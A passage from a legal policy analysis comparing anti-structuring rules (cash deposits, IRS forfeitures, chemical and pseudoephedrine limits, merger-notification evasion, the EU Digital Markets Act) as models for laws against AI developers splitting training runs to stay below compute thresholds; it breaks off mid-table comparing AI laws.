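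Courts have disagreed about how much the prosecution must prove. The decisions concern an earlier statute with the same key phrases. In *Regina v Leask* (1999), according to a summary of the judgment, the New South Wales Court of Criminal Appeal upheld 42 convictions, with fines totaling A$35,000. It held that the prosecution did not have to prove that Leask knew the law distinguished reportable from non-reportable transactions. Prosecutors still had to prove that he aimed to avoid a report, so the difference from American law is smaller than it seems.

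In *Lee v R* (2007), a majority of the same court described the required purpose as the one that actually motivated the defendant, so "reasonable to conclude" does not make the offense a test of how things looked to others. But one judge thought the phrase replaced the ordinary criminal standard of proof, and the others did not settle the point. If he was right, the prosecution could succeed by showing that the conclusion was reasonable, even if the jury had reasonable doubts about it.

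### Mixed motives and innocent defendants

Suppose the shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every evening, for fear of burglars, is also pleased to avoid the reports. In the United States, she can stay silent at trial, and the jury must acquit her if it has a reasonable doubt about her purpose. In Australia, if her deposits reasonably suggest evasion, she has to prove that her main concern was the burglars. A letter from her insurer limiting the cash she may keep overnight would help a great deal. Without documents, the outcome depends on whether the court believes her.

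The American statute gives less protection to people with mixed motives. It does not say how large a part evading reports must play in a person's motives. At oral argument in *Sperrazza*, the court asked about someone who earns $9,000 a week and deposits it weekly in cash, intending "at least in part" to avoid reports. The government's lawyer suggested that this person was committing a crime. Rosenbaum warned in her dissent that the ruling could expose people with much smaller deposits to prosecution if they went to the bank often enough. The Eleventh Circuit majority replied that people who simply go to the bank often are safe because they have no evasive purpose. That answer covers most customers, but not the one in the court's question, who has both an evasive purpose and an ordinary one. In Australia, he would have a defense if he could prove that he made the deposits mainly to keep his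 pay safe.

The Australian offense therefore covers fewer people but makes it harder for some of them to defend themselves. Both features matter for AI developers, who will often have several reasons for dividing a run. A company might train in stages because it wants to release an early version, and its lawyers might point out that each stage falls below the threshold. A sensible test is whether the company would have divided the work the same way without a threshold. If so, avoiding the law was not its dominant purpose, even if the lawyers welcomed the result.

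The reversed burden is harder to defend. The Australian Law Reform Commission (2016) wrote that placing a legal burden on defendants on an issue essential to their guilt arguably interferes most with the presumption of innocence. It suggested that any review of such laws should consider whether an evidential burden would be enough. The usual argument for reversing the burden is that defendants know their own purpose better than anyone else does. That argument is reasonable for one person handling cash alone, but it is less persuasive for a large training run, because many people have to plan the run, mostly in writing that investigators can read with a warrant.

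An AI developer that splits its training for ordinary reasons also faces more risk than most bank customers, because splitting a run is normal engineering. If training in stages were enough to shift the legal burden, many developers might have to prove their innocence. An evidential burden would be much lighter, because a developer could meet it with evidence of an ordinary reason, such as an electricity contract or release schedule. The prosecution would then have to show that this was not the real reason.

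### What the evidence would be in AI training

The signs that courts use in cash cases have counterparts in the records of a training run, but each also has an innocent explanation.

| Evidence | In the cash cases | In training records | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts just under the limit | MacPherson's 23 deposits of $9,000 to $9,200 | Stages or accounts that repeatedly stop slightly below the threshold | The developer ran out of data, money or rented time |
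| Timing | Deposits at three banks on the same day, on six days | Chips booked for the next stage before the last one ends; splitting that starts when a threshold takes effect | A planned series of product releases |
| Several institutions | Thomas's withdrawals at 28 branches | Work spread over several cloud accounts, providers or newly formed companies | No single provider had enough chips or electricity |
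| Messages | Sperrazza's remark to his partner about avoiding reports | Emails, budget requests and earlier versions of the training plan | A compliance note that merely records the size of each stage |
| Prior warnings | Citibank's four reports on MacPherson's withdrawals | Earlier notices to the regulator, or a letter from it | Careful developers know the rules as well |
| Cost without benefit | 32 deposits where one would have done | Delays, idle chips or transfers of weights that engineers cannot explain | Power shortages or equipment failures |
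| Changing explanations | Thomas's inconsistent stories | Different descriptions of one job to a cloud provider and a regulator | Confusion between departments |

Amounts just under the limit would be weaker evidence of evasion for training compute than for cash, because compute is harder to count. In the three-stage example, this evidence would be absent, since each stage uses less than half of the permitted amount. The stages are more like Nersesian's $1,000 money orders, where the jury had to infer a purpose from the splitting alone.

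Prior warnings would also add little evidence of an evasive purpose. They mattered in MacPherson's case because he denied knowing about the reports. Large AI developers usually know the rules, so proof of knowledge would not distinguish a developer that divided its work to evade them from one that did so because it lacked electricity.

Messages would be much more useful. One of Sperrazza's partners testified that Sperrazza had said he kept his checks below $10,000 "to avoid any reports." A research director's message asking for three runs so that the company will not have to notify anyone would be just as damaging. Prosecutors would still have to distinguish an instruction to split, such as "divide it so that each stage is under 10^26," from a statement of fact that any competent compliance department might write down, such as "each stage is under 10^26." Some of the most revealing discussions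 may be with lawyers, and prosecutors usually cannot see those.

The court in *MacPherson* relied most on evidence that the defendant accepted inconvenience for no apparent benefit, which is the hardest kind of evidence to apply to AI training. Making 32 deposits is a nuisance, and it gains an honest customer nothing if he could deposit the whole sum at once. Pausing a training run and resuming it from saved weights takes little effort, and the saved weights are useful if a machine fails or if the developer wants to release an early version. A jury could therefore infer much less from three stages of training than from three trips to the bank. Splitting a run between unconnected companies is more expensive and harder to explain. In both cases, the developer's own history may be useful evidence. If it trained its earlier models in unbroken runs, had enough chips and power to do so again, and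 began dividing the work only when a threshold took effect, it would need to explain the change.

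## Structuring seizures from people with lawful money

For years the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the U.S. tax agency, seized people's money because of a pattern in their deposits and asked for their explanations afterward. A jury, by contrast, hears any explanation the defendant offers before it decides what such a pattern means. Many of the people whose money was seized ran small cash businesses and had earned it lawfully. Congress restricted these seizures in 2019.

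The IRS used civil forfeiture, a proceeding against the property itself. The IRS's *9.7.2 Civil Seizure and Forfeiture* states that this proceeding does not depend on prosecuting the owner. It requires less proof than a conviction because nobody risks prison. Agents can seize an account once a judge finds probable cause to suspect structuring, and the government can keep the money if it shows that structuring is more likely than not.

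### A restaurant and a convenience store

Carole Hinders ran Mrs. Lady's Mexican Food, a cash-only restaurant near Spirit Lake, Iowa. In May 2013 the IRS seized the $32,820.56 in its bank account. An agent had reviewed her bank records and found frequent deposits of $5,000 to $9,500 and none above $10,000, according to Midpage (2016), a summary of the appeals court's opinion in her case.

Hinders's lawyers gave her side in the Institute for Justice's *Iowa Forfeiture*. She had been robbed and didn't want cash to pile up in the restaurant, so she went to the bank often. Her mother, who used to keep the books, had told her that deposits over $10,000 meant "extra paperwork" for the bank, and Hinders had kept hers smaller for more than 30 years. She first heard the word "structuring" when two agents came to her house to tell her they had emptied the account.

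Fear of robbery explains why Hinders made frequent deposits but not why she kept them under $10,000, which she admitted doing on purpose. Her defense was that she didn't know banks had to report larger deposits to the government, much like Baydoun, the bank customer who had heard only about a "form." The case never reached a jury. The government sued to keep the money in October 2013, asked to drop the case in December 2014 and returned the money on February 4, 2015 (Midpage, 2015). Hinders had been without it for more than 20 months and had borrowed from her family to pay the restaurant's bills. She then asked for her legal costs and interest, but the Eighth Circuit refused because the government had dropped the case without a ruling that changed anyone's legal rights, according to Justia's *United States v. Hinders* (2016).

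Lyndon McLellan owned a gas station and convenience store in rural Fairmont, North Carolina. In July 2014 the IRS seized his entire bank account, $107,702.66, because he had made deposits of less than $10,000. It offered to give back half, according to the Institute for Justice's *Federal Court Rules in Favor of Convenience Store Owner* (2016). The government dropped the case in May 2015. *Federal Government to Return $107,702 Seized From North Carolina Convenience Store Owner* (Quinn, 2015) reported that the prosecutor attributed the decision to a new Justice Department policy. McLellan got his money back that June.

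By then McLellan had spent nearly $20,000 on lawyers and accountants, according to The Robesonian's *Judge dismisses IRS case against local businessman*. In February 2016 a judge dismissed the case permanently, which allowed him to seek reimbursement. Hinders could not seek it, because the judge in her case had left the government free to sue again.

### What the auditors found

The same law firm represented both owners and had good reason to choose sympathetic clients. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) provides better evidence of how typical the two owners were. It is an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's watchdog.

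The auditors started with 431 closed investigations in which the IRS had used civil forfeiture, mainly for structuring, in fiscal years 2012 to 2014. They drew a random sample of 306 and dropped five that did not fit. They then read the warrant applications, interview notes and settlements they could get. They set aside 23 cases in which they could not tell where the money came from or whether the owner had committed another crime, which left 278.

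In 252 of those, or 91 percent, the auditors found no evidence that the money came from crime or that the owner had done anything illegal apart from the alleged structuring. The IRS had identified tax violations in 21 of the 252. In the other 231 cases, the government kept $17.1 million. Most of the 252 cases involved businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and gas stations.

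The sample covered about 70 percent of the investigations, so chance is unlikely to have distorted the result much. But "lawful" here means only that the auditors found no evidence of illegality. In most of the 231 cases, they found no sign that the IRS had looked for a tax crime, so some owners may have been hiding income. The sample also excluded money seized through criminal forfeiture, so the 91 percent figure is weak evidence about the people prosecutors charged with structuring.

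The auditors could examine the evidence behind the seizure in 235 investigations. Agents had listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000 in 209 of them and transactions on consecutive days in 203. But 68 of the lists also included transactions above $10,000, which someone determined to avoid reports would be unlikely to have made. Agents had interviewed the owner before the seizure in only six of the 235 investigations.

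Agents usually interviewed owners after the seizure, often on the same day. In 110 of the 229 interviews with surviving records, agents told the owner about the seizure only at the end. They mentioned the right to remain silent in only five of the 229. Fifty-four owners gave explanations that the auditors considered reasonable, such as an insurance policy that limited how much cash they could handle. In 43 of those cases, the auditors found no sign that agents had considered the explanation.

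The interviews also contain the best evidence for the IRS. In 141 of the 229, the owner knew that transactions above $10,000 required some kind of form and admitted deliberately staying below that amount. Many of these people had probably committed the offense. Thirty-nine owners said they wanted to keep their transactions from the government, and one "wanted to avoid an audit," like the business owner in Justice Ginsburg's example. Others may have thought, as Hinders said she did, that they were only saving the bank some work. The audit shows that the IRS took the owners' money before trying to find out whether they were guilty of structuring, but it does not show that most of them were innocent.

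Only one owner in the sample pursued the case to a judge's ruling, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline. In at least 37 cases, the government appeared to have offered not to prosecute as part of a settlement. The results had little to do with the strength of the evidence. A car dealership that denied structuring lost all of the roughly $262,000 seized from it, while a gun dealer got back $450,000 of the $500,000 seized from him despite evidence that he had structured $940,000 to avoid a tax audit.

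The agencies involved also had a financial interest. About $25 million of the $57.5 million forfeited in civil structuring cases from fiscal 2012 to 2015 went to state, local and other federal agencies. The audit does not establish that this money influenced which cases the agencies pursued, but sharing in forfeitures gave them a reason to prefer quick seizures to slow investigations.

The Institute for Justice, which litigates for owners, published its own count in Carpenter and Salzman's *Seize First, Question Later* (2015), two years before the audit. It reported that the IRS seized more than $242 million in over 2,500 suspected structuring cases from 2005 to 2012, and that the annual number of seizures rose fivefold. In at least a third of the cases, the IRS alleged nothing beyond a series of cash transactions under $10,000. The auditors found a much higher share of lawful cases, possibly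 because they read individual case files while the institute relied on IRS data.

### The reforms of 2014 and 2019

In October 2014 the IRS announced that it would stop seizing lawful money for structuring alone unless there were "exceptional circumstances" and a senior official approved. The Justice Department adopted a similar policy in March 2015. The number of investigations with civil structuring seizures had already fallen from 241 in 2012 to 171 in fiscal 2014, and it fell to 22 in fiscal 2015.

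The policy did not cover past seizures, and the IRS had not defined "exceptional circumstances" by the time of the audit. In December 2014, two months after the announcement, the government sued to keep McLellan's money. His lawyers complained about this in the Institute for Justice's *IRS Caught Violating Its Own Civil Forfeiture Policy* (2015). TIGTA reviewed 28 investigations with seizures in fiscal 2015 and thought the government had acted inconsistently with the policy in five. In another three, it found no evidence that the IRS had followed the policy, though the IRS disputed this.

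In 2016 the IRS sent about 1,860 letters inviting owners to ask for their money back, and it received 454 petitions. The auditors wanted the IRS to return the $17.1 million to the 231 owners in the sample without waiting for petitions, because people whom agents had accused of a felony might be afraid to apply, but the IRS did not agree.

Congress made the main restriction binding in the Taxpayer First Act, signed on July 1, 2019. The forfeiture statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, now allows the IRS to seize property for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner structured it to conceal another violation of criminal law. The IRS must try to find the owners and notify them within 30 days of the seizure. An owner then has 30 days to request a hearing. A judge must find probable cause that the owner structured the money and that it meets one of those two conditions,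 within 30 days of the request unless the court allows more time. Otherwise the IRS must return the money. Under these rules, Hinders would normally have had a decision or her money within about three months.

The 2019 act restricts only seizures by the IRS. Structuring lawful money is still a crime, and courts must still order anyone convicted of it to forfeit all the property involved. In nine of the cases TIGTA sampled, prosecutors had charged lawful businesses, including pharmacies and water parks, and their owners with structuring without evidence of any other offense, and the act would not prevent such prosecutions today.

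An older protection lets banks exempt some established businesses from cash reports, but it did little for owners like Hinders because it generally covers only businesses that often make cash transactions above $10,000. To qualify, Hinders would first have had to make the larger deposits she was avoiding to spare her bank the reports.

### The case for pursuing lawful money

Richard Weber, the head of criminal investigation at the IRS, defended the seizures by saying that the law doesn't distinguish between legal and illegal sources of money, according to Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases*. He was right about the law, but the IRS still needed a reason to use its authority to seize the money.

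Taxation is a better reason, because money from a lawful business can still be income that the owner hides from the tax authorities. Banks' reports may be the only record of such income, and the IRS estimated that the cash economy cost it more than $100 billion in unpaid tax in 2001. If people could lawfully avoid reports whenever the government had no evidence of another crime, investigators would often lose the information they needed to discover one.

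In *Sperrazza* (2015), the court upheld the anesthesiologist Robert Sperrazza's convictions for tax evasion and structuring, along with an order to forfeit $870,238.99. The Washington Legal Foundation's *United States v. Sperrazza* (2016) described his conduct as central to what Congress meant to punish, but conceded that the forfeiture was large for a regulatory offense involving lawful earnings and that the decision made wrongful prosecutions more likely. Under the 2019 act, the IRS can still seize money structured to conceal another crime, such as tax evasion, so his case is a weak argument for the seizures that Congress stopped.

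FinCEN's *Structuring Charges Help Elderly Victim Recover Stolen Funds* gives a more practical reason to keep the offense, though the case again involves stolen money. A woman who had stolen from her elderly mother pleaded guilty to structuring about $170,000, and the prosecutor said no other charge would have helped recover the money.

Structuring convictions now appear to be rare. As of July, TRAC, a Syracuse University research center that tracks federal enforcement, listed four for fiscal 2026 on its page for section 5324 of the U.S. Code. The fiscal year had over two months left, and the page does not show how many of the four involved lawful money.

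### Which safeguard would have prevented which error

An interview before the seizure would have most helped the owners who had good explanations. An agent could have confirmed an explanation such as an insurance limit with one phone call. The IRS seized first because owners might move the money, which is a real risk with a bank account. An AI regulator has less need to hurry, because a developer cannot move a data center overnight and the regulator can order the developer to preserve its records while preparing an answer.

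Requiring evidence of purpose beyond the pattern would also have protected people with innocent habits, but it would have done little for the 141 owners who knew about the form and admitted staying under the limit. The rule Congress adopted in 2019, which requires an illegal source or the concealment of another crime, would have protected most of them.

That rule is hard to copy for AI training because computing power is not normally the proceeds of a crime. A legislature could instead limit the offense to developers who split a run to conceal another violation, such as skipping a mandatory safety test. But if the test is mandatory only above the threshold and the law counts each piece of the run separately, a developer who splits the run never has to perform the test. There is then no other violation to conceal, and the offense does not cover the conduct it was written for. A lower penalty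 for developers who broke no other rule would limit the damage better.

A prompt hearing addresses a different problem. Owners settled because they could not afford to wait or to fight. An AI developer can afford lawyers but may be just as unable to wait. If a regulator could halt a training run on suspicion of splitting, a few months' delay might cost the developer more than the eventual fine, and it might settle even with a good defense. It would need a quick hearing as much as Hinders did, and a right to recover its costs if the regulator dropped the case.

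These protections also have to be in the statute. The IRS already had a policy against seizing lawful money when the government sued to keep McLellan's.

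## Laws against splitting chemical purchases, mergers and online platforms

Some laws outside banking also address splitting to stay under a threshold. In the United States, it is a crime to divide chemical purchases so that nobody has to record them, and a separate law limits how much of a common cold medicine anyone can buy, whatever the reason. American merger rules disregard the form of a deal if the companies chose it to avoid notifying the government. The EU's Digital Markets Act forbids online platforms from splitting their services to stay below its thresholds. A legislature could adapt any of these approaches for AI training, and some require neither proof of purpose nor a criminal trial.

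### Small amounts of chemicals

Many chemicals used to make illegal drugs also have ordinary industrial uses, so American law lets companies trade in them but requires records of large sales. The eCFR's *Maintenance of records*, part of the federal drug regulations, sets the thresholds. For potassium permanganate sold within the country, the threshold is 55 kilograms, and the seller has to add up a customer's purchases over a calendar month. Someone who buys 30 kilograms on the 5th and another 30 on the 20th exceeds the threshold. The equivalent rule for cash adds up transactions over only one business day. A chemical seller with several locations must also have a system for detecting customers who spread their purchases among them to avoid the threshold.

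The count still restarts every month, and one seller generally can't see what a customer buys from another. Section 841(c)(3) of title 21, in the U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts A* (2020), is aimed at people who exploit these gaps. A person commits a crime by receiving or distributing a reportable amount of a listed chemical "in units small enough" to need no record or report, with the intent to evade those requirements. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison.

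Splitting chemical purchases to avoid reporting is very close to cash structuring, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* (2010) lists it as "Structuring Chemical Transactions." The prosecutor has to prove an intent to evade, and the total has to be large enough to report. Buyers and sellers can both commit the offense, so a wholesaler who splits a customer's order to avoid the paperwork can be guilty even if the customer doesn't know about it. The AI counterpart would be a cloud provider that divides a developer's order into smaller ones to avoid reporting it.

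The defendant does not have to know that the chemical will end up in drugs. Someone who knows this, or has reasonable cause to believe it, commits a different offense, which carries up to 20 years in prison for chemicals on the first of the government's two lists. Congress therefore treated evading the records as serious, but less serious than knowingly supplying an illegal laboratory. An AI law could similarly distinguish between a developer who avoids a notification and one who goes on to train a model it knows the law bans.

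A nearby provision of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to create a chemical mixture to evade the same requirements. Mixing changes the product instead of dividing it, so it is comparable to the "modifying" that Seferis and Fist include in their definition of compute structuring. Congress wrote separate provisions for splitting and mixing, although the sentencing manual puts them under one heading. Separate provisions would also suit AI, because proving that a developer disguised a training run takes different evidence from proving that it divided one.

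For some chemicals the regulations set no threshold. Wholesalers of pseudoephedrine, for example, must record every transaction, so they and their customers gain nothing by splitting. The regulations are more lenient with acetone, toluene and one other solvent. Sellers don't have to add up domestic sales of these over the month, presumably because so many ordinary businesses buy them repeatedly. An AI regulator could also make splitting pointless by requiring a record of every training run, but this would burden the university groups and small companies that a threshold is meant to spare.

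### A limit on cold medicine

Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in many cold and allergy medicines, is also the main ingredient in methamphetamine made in small American laboratories. Congress restricted its retail sale in 2006. The U.S. Code's *Regulation of listed chemicals and certain machines* bars a store from selling one purchaser more than 3.6 grams a day, "without regard to the number of transactions." The store must keep the medicine where customers can't reach it, check the buyer's identification and enter the sale in a logbook.

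A second limit applies to buyers, who may not knowingly purchase more than 9 grams at retail within 30 days, according to the Drug Enforcement Administration's summary *CMEA General Information* (2006). In the agency's conversion chart, that equals 366 ordinary 30-milligram tablets, and the daily limit equals 146.

Both limits apply whatever the buyer's reason for wanting the medicine, so a prosecutor does not have to show that the buyer meant to make drugs or avoid a record. The FDA, which regulates medicines, told people with chronic sinus problems in a Q&A about the law that the limits would apply to them too. Nine grams is about 12 tablets a day, which is probably enough for one patient. But a parent buying for a whole family with hay fever could exceed it, and she would break the law if she knew how much she was buying, even if the family took every tablet.

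### Many buyers under the limit

*Drug Control* (2013), a study by the Government Accountability Office, examined what happened after these limits took effect. Police reported more than 24,000 methamphetamine lab incidents in 2004, including dump sites and seized equipment. The number fell to about 7,000 in 2007, after the states and then Congress had restricted sales, but was back above 15,000 by 2010.

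Officials gave two main reasons for the increase. One was a new production technique that could make a batch from a smaller purchase of pseudoephedrine. Better algorithms weaken a compute threshold in much the same way. The other was "smurfing," in which several people each buy the legal amount and pass it to someone who makes the drug or resells the tablets. A box that cost $7 or less in a store could resell for $30 to $100. The Tennessee Comptroller of the Treasury (2013) also reported that producers were paying other people to buy for them.

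By December 2012, 19 states had electronic systems that checked each sale against a central database and flagged it for refusal if the buyer had reached the limit. Seventeen of them shared one system, the National Precursor Log Exchange, which counted a person's purchases across all the participating states. It recorded about 15.5 million purchases and 435,406 blocked sales in 2011, when 11 states were using it, and 18.7 million purchases and 500,031 blocked sales in the first seven months of 2012, with 17 states. In both periods, it blocked a little under three sales for every hundred purchases. Not everyone it blocked was trying to evade the law, since the system also stops buyers who are too young, and some customers had probably lost count.

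As an aggregation rule should, the database made it pointless for one person to go from store to store, without anyone having to ask about the buyer's purpose. Even so, lab incidents rose in the three states that had used electronic tracking the longest. Between 2007 and 2011, they went from 310 to 1,758 in Kentucky, from 114 to 1,006 in Oklahoma and from 603 to 2,326 in Tennessee. The real increase was probably larger, because federal money for cleaning up labs ran out for part of 2011 and police had less reason to report them. The figures show that people could get around a limit on individuals by working together. They do not prove that tracking was useless, since the new technique spread in the same years and incidents might have risen even faster without tracking.

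In 2012 a routine traffic stop in Tennessee led police to a group of at least eight people who had used over 70 false IDs to buy more than 664 grams of pseudoephedrine in nine months. The tracking system had blocked only one of their purchases. The false IDs probably helped them avoid attention but hardly increased the total, since eight people buying 9 grams a month under their own names would have had 648 grams after nine months. The limit applied to each person separately, so enforcing it didn't require the system to connect the buyers.

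Officials in Indiana and Tennessee also complained that blocking sales made investigations harder. Under the states' earlier systems, a buyer who went over the limit got the medicine, and the police got a name and grounds for a search warrant. After the states began blocking these sales, such buyers no longer stood out. A cloud provider that automatically refused orders above a compute threshold might have the same effect, because its customers would learn to stay below the threshold. If the provider accepted the order and reported it, the regulator would at least know whom to ask, but this would be useful only if the regulator could act before the training ended.

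Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription. In Mississippi, lab incidents fell by 66 percent from their peak to about 321 in 2011. GAO thought prescriptions appeared to have helped, but incidents also fell by more than half in neighboring Arkansas and Louisiana, which had no such law, and the 2011 figures are incomplete everywhere. Missouri provides a better comparison. Between 2010 and 2011, incidents there rose by almost 7 percent statewide but fell by nearly half in the southeast, where most of the towns and counties with their own prescription rules were. The AI counterpart would be a license for each large training run, which would also burden everyone with a legitimate reason to request one.

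### Canon and Toshiba Medical Systems

American merger law is a closer parallel to AI training because the companies that try to evade it are large and have good lawyers. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice before a large acquisition and then wait, usually for 30 days, while the agencies decide whether to investigate. The Federal Register's *United States v. Canon Inc. and Toshiba Corporation* (2019) reprints the government's complaint in the best-known evasion case and quotes the rule the complaint relied on, section 801.90 of the merger regulations. Under that rule, the authorities disregard any transaction or other device used "for the purpose of avoiding" the act and apply the law to the "substance of the transaction."

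In July 2015 the Japanese company Toshiba revealed that it had overstated its profits by billions of dollars. To repair its finances, it decided to sell its subsidiary Toshiba Medical Systems, and it needed to record the proceeds before its fiscal year ended on March 31, 2016. In late February it was still negotiating with Canon. That left too little time for merger reviews in the United States and several other countries. According to the complaint, the two companies then did the following:

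1. They had a law firm set up a new company, MS Holding, to hold the voting shares of Toshiba Medical Systems until the competition authorities had approved the sale.
2. Toshiba rearranged its ownership of the subsidiary into 20 voting shares, one non-voting share and 100 options to acquire almost 135 million ordinary shares.
3. MS Holding bought the 20 voting shares for about $900.
4. Canon paid about $6.1 billion for the non-voting share and the options.
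5. Canon notified the American authorities and waited. In December 2016 it exercised the options, for about one dollar, and took formal control.
6. Toshiba Medical Systems bought back MS Holding's shares at a fixed price.

Toshiba had its money by March 17, two weeks before the deadline. Taken separately, none of the transactions that month required a notification, because MS Holding had paid far too little to trigger one and Canon had acquired no voting shares.

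The government argued that Canon had owned the business since March 17. Under the merger regulations, the owner is whoever has the real benefits and risks of ownership, such as the right to any increase in value, the risk of a loss and the power to vote or sell the shares. MS Holding could neither gain nor lose, because it would get a fixed price however well the business did. A similar test could help a court decide whether several AI companies are really working on one training run. The court could look at who pays for the computing, who decides what to train and who keeps the weights.

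The complaint also separates Toshiba's reason for selling the business, which was to improve its accounts, from its reason for using MS Holding, which was to avoid the waiting period. The companies had admitted that they did not think a direct purchase could get through merger review in time. A court could make the same distinction for an AI developer with several motives, because wanting to sell a better model explains why the developer trained it but not why it divided the work.

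Canon did notify the authorities, but only after it had paid. The FTC says it makes no difference whether a device avoids the filing or merely delays it. Timing would matter just as much under a law that required developers to notify a regulator before training. If a developer splits a run and reports the total only once the model is finished, the regulator has lost its chance to intervene.

The government asked for a civil penalty of at least $6.36 million from each company but settled for $2.5 million each. The companies also had to set up compliance programs and accept inspections. The European Commission, which enforces EU merger law, also took action against Canon. The law firm Willkie (2019) reported that the EU's competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, said merger control depends on companies not "jumping the gun." Jones Day's *Transaction "Designed" to Evade Merger Control Leads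 to U.S. and EU Penalties* (2019) put Canon's total penalties in the EU, the United States and China at more than $34 million if the European decision stood. More than $31 million of this was therefore due outside the United States. Toshiba paid only its American penalty.

Canon's American penalty was about 0.04 percent of the purchase price. The prospect of such a penalty seems unlikely to have changed the plans of a company that urgently needed $6.1 billion, or to worry a developer that can rent 40,000 chips for three months.

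### A price just below the threshold

A July 2026 case is closer to ordinary splitting than Canon and Toshiba's use of an intermediary, because the companies allegedly divided the price. The FTC (2026) accused the medical device maker Edwards Lifesciences of buying a smaller company, JC Medical, from Genesis MedTech without notifying the authorities. Deals had to be worth at least $119.5 million to require notification. Edwards had agreed to pay $115 million, plus further payments if JC Medical reached certain milestones, and at the same time agreed to invest $25 million in Genesis.

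The FTC considered the investment part of the price, which would bring the total to $140 million even without the milestone payments. According to the complaint, Edwards wanted to avoid a review because it was also negotiating to buy JenaValve, JC Medical's only competitor. Edwards announced or attempted the JenaValve purchase a day after completing the first, and a court blocked it in January 2026. Edwards agreed to pay $10 million and Genesis $2 million, but neither admitted wrongdoing. Edwards told MedTech Dive that it had complied with the law.

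Because the companies settled, no court decided whether the $25 million was a real investment or part of the price. A simple aggregation rule would have avoided that question by adding together everything Edwards paid Genesis at the time, but it would also have covered a buyer that made a genuine investment in the seller's other business. A purpose test protects that buyer but makes disputes longer.

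The $12 million total was the largest penalty ever for failing to make such a filing, but it was lenient for a violation that lasted almost two years. The law sets a maximum penalty for each day of violation, and the National Law Review calculated that Edwards paid about 25 percent of the maximum and Genesis about 5 percent, compared with about 75 percent for Canon and Toshiba.

The FTC might never have discovered the violation if Edwards had not also tried to buy JenaValve. Cooley's *FTC Secures Record $12 Million Penalty for HSR Violation* (2026) suggests that the case grew out of the FTC's investigation of that deal. The Tennessee police also found their pseudoephedrine buyers by chance. A rule against evasion does not help a regulator discover it, and where nobody has to file anything, the regulator cannot look for missing filings.

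### Splitting an online service

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on "gatekeepers," large companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it reaches certain thresholds for size and number of users. It must notify the European Commission within two months of reaching them, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb.

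Article 13, as reproduced in Prighter's *Practices of Gatekeepers that limit contestability or are unfair*, prohibits a company from using contractual, commercial, technical or any other means to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its platform services in order to circumvent the thresholds. For example, a company that tried to get under the user threshold by turning one app into two would violate it. The same company could lawfully let its user numbers fall by advertising less, just as an AI developer can lawfully train a smaller model.

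The main consequence of splitting under Article 13 is that the Commission can still designate the company as a gatekeeper, and the usual duties then apply. If the Commission suspects splitting, it can demand any information it needs to check. Demanding information is a much better first step than the IRS's seizures.

Companies that reach the thresholds can argue that they should not count as gatekeepers. In November 2025 Apple notified the Commission that its advertising and Maps services had both reached the thresholds, but argued that neither was an important gateway to customers. According to a document published by the Council of the European Union, the Commission then had 45 working days to decide whether those arguments were substantial enough and whether to open an investigation. Critics think the test is too strict. The International Center for Law & Economics objects that the Commission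 can reject a company's arguments for failing to "manifestly" call into question the presumption that it is a gatekeeper.

The European Commission says it continuously assesses attempts at circumvention. But the act dates only from 2022, so there is far less experience enforcing it than enforcing the drug and merger laws.

### Counting the parts or proving the purpose

The table compares the four rules. The pseudoephedrine limits are the only ones that need no proof of an evasive purpose.

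| Rule | Who is responsible | Purpose the authorities must show | What they join together | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 841(c)(3), chemicals | Buyer or seller | Intent to evade records or reports | Small units that make up a reportable amount | Criminal, up to ten years in prison |
| Pseudoephedrine limits | Store for the daily limit, buyer for the 30-day limit | None, though the buyer must act knowingly | All purchases by one person | Criminal for the buyer; blocked sales in states with tracking |
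| Rule 801.90, mergers | Both companies | Purpose of avoiding the filing or waiting period | Steps and payments that are one deal in substance | Civil penalty for each day |
| Article 13, platforms | The platform company | Aim of getting around the thresholds | Parts of one service, however the company divides it | Designation as a gatekeeper despite the split |

An aggregation rule can handle far more cases than prosecutors can, because a database could add up the grams in half a million attempted purchases over seven months, while prosecutors could not have examined the purpose of each one. The result also doesn't depend on the quality of a buyer's explanation or lawyer.

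Such a rule has to specify what to add up, so people can try to evade it by finding what it leaves out. The monthly total for chemicals doesn't count purchases made the following month, nor does the pseudoephedrine limit count purchases made by someone else. Legislators would face a similar problem with AI. If the law adds up compute by company, three companies could take turns training one model, and each would start counting from zero. Adding up compute by model solves that problem but might cover firms that evaded nothing, such as a small firm that adds a little training to a model someone else published and exceeds the threshold because of compute it never paid for or controlled.

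How much these mistakes matter depends on what happens above the threshold. When a bank adds up a shopkeeper's deposits, she loses a little privacy and the bank fills out the form. A patient who reaches the pseudoephedrine limit has to go without the medicine or find another one. A developer that trains in stages because of a power shortage can reasonably be required to notify a regulator, but it would have a much stronger complaint if the threshold triggered a ban, as in some proposed treaties. An aggregation rule attached to a ban therefore needs exceptions, or a procedure like Apple's for showing that the rule should not apply.

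A purpose rule is most useful where separate people or companies work together. Adding up each person's purchases did not stop the eight buyers in Tennessee, and adding up each company's voting shares would have missed Canon. In both cases, the participants shared a plan. A law could add the parts together when there is such a plan, which would leave out companies that merely use the same published model.

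A purpose rule does not have to create a crime. Rule 801.90 and Article 13 both apply the law as if the split had not happened. An AI law could do the same by treating a training run as a single run if the developer split it to avoid the threshold. The developer would then face the ordinary penalty for failing to notify, so a mistaken finding would cost it money but would not send anyone to prison.

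The American merger cases suggest that a rule against evasion works only if the penalty is large enough. Before making evasion a crime, a legislature could set a civil penalty as a share of the training run's cost, so that a developer could not treat it as a minor expense. Criminal liability would still add a deterrent, because the executives who approve a split don't pay the company's fine but could go to prison themselves.

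## How AI laws and a draft treaty add up training compute

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both add up the compute used across a model's training stages, so a developer that trains a model in three stages has the same duties as one that trains it in a single run. A draft treaty from 2025 sets much lower limits but applies them to each training run separately, which leaves it unclear whether three linked stages would exceed them.

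| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
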